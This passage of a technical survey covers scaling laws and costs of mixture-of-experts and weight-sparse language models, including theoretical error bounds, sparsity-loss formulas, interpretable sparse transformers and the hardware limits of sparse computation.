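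Serving a trained model also takes more memory bandwidth than its number of active parameters suggests. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that a batch of $b$ tokens needs a share $1-(1-1/s)^b$ of the experts when each token activates one expert in $s$. With one in 32 active, a single token needs 3% of the experts and a batch of 100 needs 96%. The amount of arithmetic still depends on the active parameters, but the memory traffic approaches that of the whole model.

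### A bound with approximation, estimation and routing terms

The fitted formulas do not explain why the exponents have the values they do. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived an error bound from assumptions about the data. The target has smoothness $\beta$, the inputs lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions inside a larger space, and training finds the network with the lowest squared error on $n$ examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expected error is at most

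$$N_{\text{act}}^{-2\beta/d}+\frac{N_{\text{act}}}{n}+\frac{L\,\ell\,k\log(eM/k)}{n}.$$

The approximation term is the error of the best network of that size. The estimation term is the error from learning the weights from limited data. The routing term is the error from choosing $k$ of $M$ experts for each of $\ell$ tokens in each of $L$ layers.

If the routing term is small, the best size balances approximation and estimation. Setting the derivative with respect to $N_{\text{act}}$ to zero gives

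$$\frac{2\beta}{d}\,N_{\text{act}}^{-2\beta/d-1}=\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad N_{\text{act}}\propto n^{d/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Substituting this into the bound gives an error proportional to $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. This is the classical rate that Schmidt-Hieber started from, except that $d$ is now the dimension of the data instead of the number of inputs.

This prediction can be tested without knowing $\beta$ or $d$. The exponent for model size is $\alpha_N=2\beta/d$, so the exponent for data should be $\alpha_N/(1+\alpha_N)$. Zoubeirou a Mayaki compared this with the fits of Ludziejewski and others:

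| Experts | Fitted exponent for model size | Predicted exponent for data | Fitted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 0.182 | 0.154 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.168 | 0.144 | 0.234 |
| 32 | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.265 |

The predicted exponent is too low for dense models, and the error grows as experts are added because the fitted exponent rises while the predicted one falls. At 32 experts, halving the part of the loss due to limited data would take about 170 times as much data according to the theory, but 14 times as much according to the fit.

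The estimation term also looks too small, because it counts only active parameters, although different inputs use different experts. If a router sends positive inputs to one expert and negative inputs to another, training has to learn two independent functions, each with its own weights. Counting all the parameters would multiply the term by $N_{\text{tot}}/N_{\text{act}}$, which leaves the exponent unchanged as long as the active share is constant.

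The routing term is tiny in the models that Zoubeirou a Mayaki trained. With four layers, 256 tokens and two of eight experts active, it adds about 4,900 to a count of 8.4 million active parameters, ignoring constants. In the experiments, the loss rose with the routing term up to a ratio of eight experts per active expert, and fell beyond that. With four experts active, increasing the total from 16 to 64 lowered the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this gain to specialisation, which a worst-case bound cannot capture.

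### Storing facts and reasoning

How many facts a model can store depends mainly on its total number of parameters. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on synthetic facts and found that they stored about two bits per parameter. They also tested an MoE with 32 experts that used 8.8% of its parameters per token. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) recounts that the MoE's capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of a dense model of the same total size when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1.5 times lower when each appeared 100 times. At 1,000 appearances, the MoE therefore stored nearly nine times as much as a dense model with as many parameters as the MoE used per token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. Both figures are far below the 16 bits a weight can hold.

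Probing results also place MoE models nearer their total size than their active size on a logarithmic scale. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained small classifiers to judge from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. The error was 0.044 for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. The trend for dense models of the same family gives an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. Interpolating between these on logarithmic scales, the error matches that of a dense model with roughly 13 billion parameters.

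Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active compute reasoned more accurately. Recall improved with more parameters, whereas reasoning was best at an intermediate number of training tokens per parameter. A sparsity level chosen to optimise loss may therefore not be best for reasoning, since the sparsest model with a given loss may be the weakest at it.

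Extra storage can also be a disadvantage when data is scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that MoE models overfit more to repeated data, as one would expect if they can memorise more with the same amount of computation.

### Larger models and current practice

| Law | Models in the fit | Held-out test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Up to 79B total, 2.7B active | The 10% of runs with the most active parameters at each granularity | Typical error 0.008 |
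| Zhao and colleagues | Up to 3.4B total, 50B tokens | Up to 9B total, 100B tokens | Average error 0.006 |
| Tian and colleagues | Leverage below 6 | Leverage above 6, and Ling-mini-beta | Predictions close, including the sevenfold saving |

The held-out errors are small, but the predicted losses were not tested far beyond the fitted range. Zhao and colleagues tested models less than three times larger than those they fitted, then calculated optima for models with a trillion parameters. The 20-day design of Sarkar and colleagues uses about 150 times the compute of their largest fitted run. Their four large runs used 15 to 20 times the compute of that fitted run, but they tested the ranking of designs, not the predicted losses.

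Two formulas that fit well can still give different best designs. For 330 billion total parameters and a fixed amount of data, Zhao and colleagues' formula puts the best share of active parameters at about 25%, while in Sarkar and colleagues' formula the loss keeps falling as that share rises. Neither group has tested its prediction at that size.

Zhao and colleagues compared their optima with nine open models from 2025. The practical optimum uses the 0.005 threshold.

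| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Lowest loss at this total size | Practical optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 3.6B | 17% | 43% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 10% | 40% | 9% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 80B | 13B | 16% | 33% | 7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106B | 12B | 11% | 31% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 9% | 27% | 6% |
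| GLM-4.5 | 355B | 32B | 9% | 25% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 37B | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000B | 32B | 3% | 20% | 5% |

Every model activates a much smaller share of its parameters than would minimise loss at its total size. Larger models tend to be sparser, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the lowest shares, in gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2, mainly to the cost of training and running the models. Earlier designs were denser. Mixtral, from 2024, activates about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, or 28%, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Among smaller models from 2026, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B activates about 9% and Gemma-4 26B-A4B about 16%, close to the shares in 2025 models of similar size.

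## Scaling laws and costs of weight-sparse models

A mixture of experts skips whole blocks of weights, which ordinary processors can do efficiently. In a weight-sparse model the zeros are scattered, and most processors take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. How useful a weight-sparse model is therefore depends on how much better it performs than a dense model with the same number of non-zero weights, and on how much more computing time each of those weights takes.

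### Width at a fixed number of weights

Golubeva and colleagues tried three ways to widen image classifiers without adding weights. The first replaced each weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones, which lowered accuracy even before any widening. The second alternated wide layers with narrow ones and barely helped. The third, which held a random set of weights at zero throughout training, worked best. On ImageNet, a sparse ResNet-18 of width 90 reached 69.56% accuracy, slightly above the 69.11% of a dense network with the same width and twice as many weights.

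Extra capacity cannot fully explain why wider, sparser networks do better with the same number of weights. In a digit classifier with one hidden layer and 3970 weights, accuracy peaked when the network was 16 to 32 times wider than the dense one. Networks without a non-linearity also improved with width, although they can compute only linear functions. In a simplified model, wider sparse networks did better when their starting kernel was closer to that of an infinitely wide network. By contrast, Yang and Wang's bound puts a dense network nearer its infinite-width limit than a sparse one with the same number of weights, but the bound may be loose.

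### A law for sparsity, size and data

Frantar and colleagues made the comparison for transformers, with 112 training runs on images and 48 on text. They pruned gradually during training to 50%, 75% or 87.5% sparsity, and the largest models kept 85 million non-zero weights. The loss followed

$$L=\big(a_S(1-S)^{b_S}+c_S\big)\,N^{-b_N}+\Big(\frac{a_D}{D}\Big)^{b_D}+c,$$

where $S$ is the sparsity, $N$ the number of non-zero weights and $D$ the amount of training data. The fit supplies the other constants. Sparsity changes only the factor in front of the size term, so it helps small and large models in the same proportion and does not alter the value of data. The formula also came close for a language model with 2.3 billion weights pruned to 75% sparsity, which kept nearly seven times as many non-zero weights as any model in the fit.

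For the language models, $a_S=16.8$, $b_S=0.72$, $c_S=45$ and $b_N=0.245$. At 75% sparsity the factor falls from 61.8 to 51.2, and a dense model would need 2.16 times as many weights as the sparse model has nonzero weights to lower the loss as much. The factor cannot fall below 45 at any sparsity, so a sparse model cannot match a dense one with more than about 3.7 times as many weights as it has nonzero weights. The real limit may be lower, because models with only one weight in 64 left were sometimes slightly worse than less sparse ones.

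A gradually pruned model needs more training operations than a dense model with as many weights as the pruned model has at the end, because the pruned model starts out much larger. The table gives figures for a language model that ends with $N$ non-zero weights, relative to a dense model with $N$ weights trained on the same data.

| Final sparsity | Size of the dense model it matches | Training operations, zeros skipped | Training operations, zeros multiplied |
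|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3.6 | 8 |

A dense model's training operations grow in proportion to its size, so the second column also gives the operations needed to train the matching dense model. If the hardware skips every zero, training the sparse model takes slightly fewer operations than training the dense one at 50% sparsity, about the same number at 75% and more at 87.5%. If the hardware multiplies the zeros, training the sparse model always takes more operations, and any saving has to come from running the trained model.

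Frantar and colleagues then fixed both $N$ and the training compute and calculated the sparsity with the lowest loss. A sparser model has more capacity, but each training example takes more compute, so the model trains on fewer of them. Early in training, more data reduces the loss more than extra capacity does. Once the data term has shrunk, capacity helps more, so the best sparsity rises with the amount of training data.

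A model's compute-optimal length is the amount of training at which a dense model of the same size makes the best use of its compute. If the computation skips zero weights, 50% sparsity becomes best at less than twice this length for images and less than three times for text. If it multiplies by the zeros anyway, this happens at about 5 times the length for images and 70 times for text. In the text formula, each further tenfold increase in training multiplies the best density (the share of nonzero weights) by about 0.6, so the best sparsity is about 70% at 700 times the compute-optimal length. Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, was trained for about 14 times its compute-optimal length.

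In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found a simpler rule for language models that started with up to 468 million parameters, in which the ordinary dense law holds if the number of parameters is replaced with its average over training. They argue that near the compute-optimal regime, each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by a nearly constant amount. The compute spent at each step is proportional to the number of active weights, so the total fall in loss depends on their average number.

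Under this rule, a sparse model and a dense model that use the same number of operations reach the same loss, and the sparse one is smaller. The table's rows for 50% and 87.5% sparsity do not quite fit the rule, but Jin and colleagues tested sparsities only up to 80%. They also left pruned weights out of their operation counts, although their program still multiplied by them.

### When the same data has to be repeated

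Both laws assume a steady supply of new text. Wu and colleagues studied training that repeats a limited supply, in 500 runs with up to 960 million non-zero weights. In their law, $U$ unique tokens repeated $R$ times after the first pass are worth

$$D'=U\Big(1+R^*\big(1-e^{-R/R^*}\big)\Big)$$

tokens of fresh text. The constant $R^*$ is 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. Sixteen passes are therefore worth about 5.3 passes of fresh text to a dense model and 7.1 to a sparse one. Wu and colleagues suggest that dense training wears out the data faster because it updates the same weights on it every time, while a changing mask spreads the updates over more weights.

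In the law fitted by Wu and colleagues, the sparsity with the lowest loss stays between 45% and 50% whatever the amount of data. At 60% sparsity, a model trained on 1.3 billion unique tokens matches the best loss a dense model can reach, with 0.68 billion weights instead of 2.6 billion and about an eighth of the operations. The reduction is large partly because a dense model needs very long training to reach its best loss on so little data. Wu and colleagues predict similar reductions for 130 billion tokens, but for models far larger than any they trained.

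### Transformers with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, went to much higher sparsity because they wanted networks that people could read. They trained small transformers on 35 billion tokens of Python code, moving gradually from dense to sparse over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. At each step AdamW, a version of Adam, updates every weight, including those at zero. The top-k rule then keeps the largest weights, with the same share kept in every matrix. A weight that has been set to zero can come back only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues think their method explores possible masks poorly.

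Many neurons also die, or stop responding to any input. A dead neuron gets no gradient that could revive it but still takes up space and computation. Gao and colleagues forced each neuron to keep at least four non-zero weights. This made dead neurons less likely but raised the loss, and they are unsure whether they would do it again.

Researchers measured how easy the models are to interpret using 20 small tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average value. The non-zero weights between these parts form a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training text. In a sparse model, the quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron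 detects a quotation mark, another tells the two kinds apart, and an attention head copies the answer to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Losses on individual tokens also correlate about as strongly between sparse and dense models as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence of a shared mechanism than this correlation, because some tokens are hard for any model.

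Fewer non-zero weights gave smaller circuits but higher loss. Adding width while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Wu and colleagues trained much larger sparse models, but they aimed for accuracy and kept at least one in 16 weights non-zero.

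### Testing the circuits and the weights

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but on one of the three tasks only two sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuit search could also find circuits that the full model does not use. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which a male name had to be followed by "is" and a female name by "when". The circuit for a real task, choosing the right pronoun, had about ten.

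In another test, a model picked the right pronoun in 81% of sentences whose two names had the same gender. Many circuits extracted from it got nearly all of these sentences wrong, because the search had used only sentences with names of opposite genders. Drori attributes this failure to the search rather than to weight-sparse training, but the 16-fold figure relies on a similar search.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights rather than circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to pick out those places, for example "the word is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight only where the function applies should undo at least 75% of the effect of zeroing it, and restoring it everywhere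 else should undo at most 25%. The function had to pass this test on ten further samples of text.

About 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model passed the test, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with only 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The shares varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the order of the four models did not change. The test shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and functions that use only nearby words will miss some weights that have a clear role.

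Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1000 times as much compute as dense ones, both to train and to run. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this inefficiency "terrible" but accepts it because weight sparsity guarantees that few parts of the network interact.

### How a graphics processor multiplies matrices

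A graphics processor handles a matrix in tiles, copying each solid block of numbers from main memory to fast memory on the chip. Circuits called tensor cores multiply blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers at a time. On Nvidia's H100, the tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at half precision, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

When one weight in 1000 is non-zero, a tile of 128 by 256 holds about 33 non-zero weights, but the tensor cores multiply all 32,768 positions. The general-purpose cores can instead fetch each non-zero weight from its own address. Those cores are about 16 times slower, so this can save time only if fewer than 6% of the weights are non-zero. Gao and colleagues found that it saved time only below about 1%, because irregular fetching is also slow.

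If the break-even point is 1%, a layer with one non-zero weight in 1000 runs about ten times faster on the general-purpose cores than the full matrix does on the tensor cores. It is still about 100 times slower than a small dense layer with the same number of weights. If the processor multiplies all the zeros, it is 1000 times slower than the small dense layer. These slowdowns span the same range as the overall estimate of 100 to 1000, though that estimate also depends on how many dense weights each sparse weight can replace.

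The 2:4 pattern allows at most two non-zeros in each group of four weights, so the tensor cores can skip half the multiplications and run up to twice as fast. Gao and colleagues measured a smaller gain, partly because the processor has to convert the weights to the compressed format. Even a twofold gain is small for a model that is 99.9% zeros, because most of the remaining multiplications are still by zero.

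At 50% sparsity, the pattern reduces accuracy only slightly. Frantar and colleagues estimate that a 2:4 model matches a dense one with 1.56 times as many weights, compared with 1.59 for scattered zeros. The stricter 1:4 pattern reaches only 1.62, compared with 2.16 for scattered zeros. Recovering the dense model's full quality can also take a lot of training. According to the 2025 paper on *CAST*, a method for patterns of this kind, training language models until they fully catch up is often infeasible.

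### Training costs that better methods could reduce

Training a layer takes three matrix products. The forward pass multiplies the weights by the inputs, and the backward pass multiplies them by the error signal. A third product, of the error signal and the inputs, gives the gradient of the weights. With density $\rho$, the first two need only a fraction $\rho$ of the dense multiplications. The third needs all of them, because the rule that picks the largest weights has to know how far each zero would move. Ignoring silent activations, training therefore takes at least

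$$\frac{2\rho+1}{3}$$

of the dense layer's operations. Even perfect sparse software could make it only three times faster.

Adam also stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. At a density of one in 1000, it stores 2000 averages for each non-zero weight. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but the models always got noticeably worse.

Starting from a dense network also adds computation. If the share of non-zero weights falls steadily from 100% to 0.1% over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Even on hardware that skipped every zero, this run would take about 250 times as many operations as one with 0.1% non-zero weights throughout.

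These are engineering problems, since sparse networks do not inherently require dense gradients, dense averages or a dense start. Gao and colleagues reached a similar final loss with schedules that removed most weights within the first few steps. RigL needs the full gradient only when the mask changes, and Wu and colleagues avoid it by regrowing connections at random. Nobody has yet shown that such methods give equally readable models at a density of one in 1000.

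*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports training models with sparse activations up to 24% faster by using custom code for scattered inactive neurons.

### The limit set by wiring

Gao and colleagues argue that part of the gap between sparse and dense models has a physical cause. A chip that handles weights one by one needs wires that can carry any weight from memory to any multiplier. Those wires take up space that a dense chip uses for more multipliers, so a sparse chip will always do fewer multiplications per unit of area.

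Yoon, Ryu and Kim (2026) note in *Sparse-on-Dense* that in SCNN, a chip for sparse image networks, the parts that route and buffer data take 3.75 times the area of the multipliers. Their design stores the weights in compressed form, unpacks them on the chip and multiplies them all, including the zeros, on an ordinary dense array. Unpacking adds about 2% to the area of the array. The design used less energy than a plain dense chip when fewer than 70% of the weights were non-zero, because it moved less data. It also did up to 11.9 times as much work per unit of area as earlier sparse chips.

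With 10% of the weights left, the lowest density tested, the sparse speech-network chip ESE did 1.8 times as much useful work per unit of area as a dense array running the same model. The dense array wastes 90% of its multiplications at that density, so ESE did about 18% as many useful multiplications per unit of area as the array would on a dense model. To break even on area, a sparse model on ESE would have to match a dense model with more than five times as many weights as it has left. Frantar and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of only 2.8 at 90% sparsity, so by that estimate ESE loses to the dense array. Sparse chips should do better against dense arrays at lower densities, but the formula's ratio never exceeds 3.7.

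Other chip designers are trying to lower the penalty. *VUSA* (2025) extends a dense array to accept any matrix that has no more non-zero weights than the array has multipliers. *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026) favours structured zeros and reports that chips built for them use up to 3.1 times less energy than the best chips for scattered zeros.

Cerebras, whose chips can skip scattered zeros, reported in 2022 that a pruned language model matched a dense one about five times its size. Frantar and colleagues point out that the pruned model was trained on more than five times as much data. Their formula predicts a loss of 1.48 for an 80% sparse model with 200 million non-zero weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 1.54 for a dense model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion. The dense model's predicted loss would be 1.40 if it were also trained on 100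 billion tokens.

Weight sparsity is most promising on current hardware when data is scarce. Wu and colleagues predict an eightfold reduction in computation for 1.3 billion tokens, assuming that the hardware skips every zero. At 60% sparsity, a processor that multiplied all the zeros would do 2.5 times as much work, so the reduction would still be about threefold.
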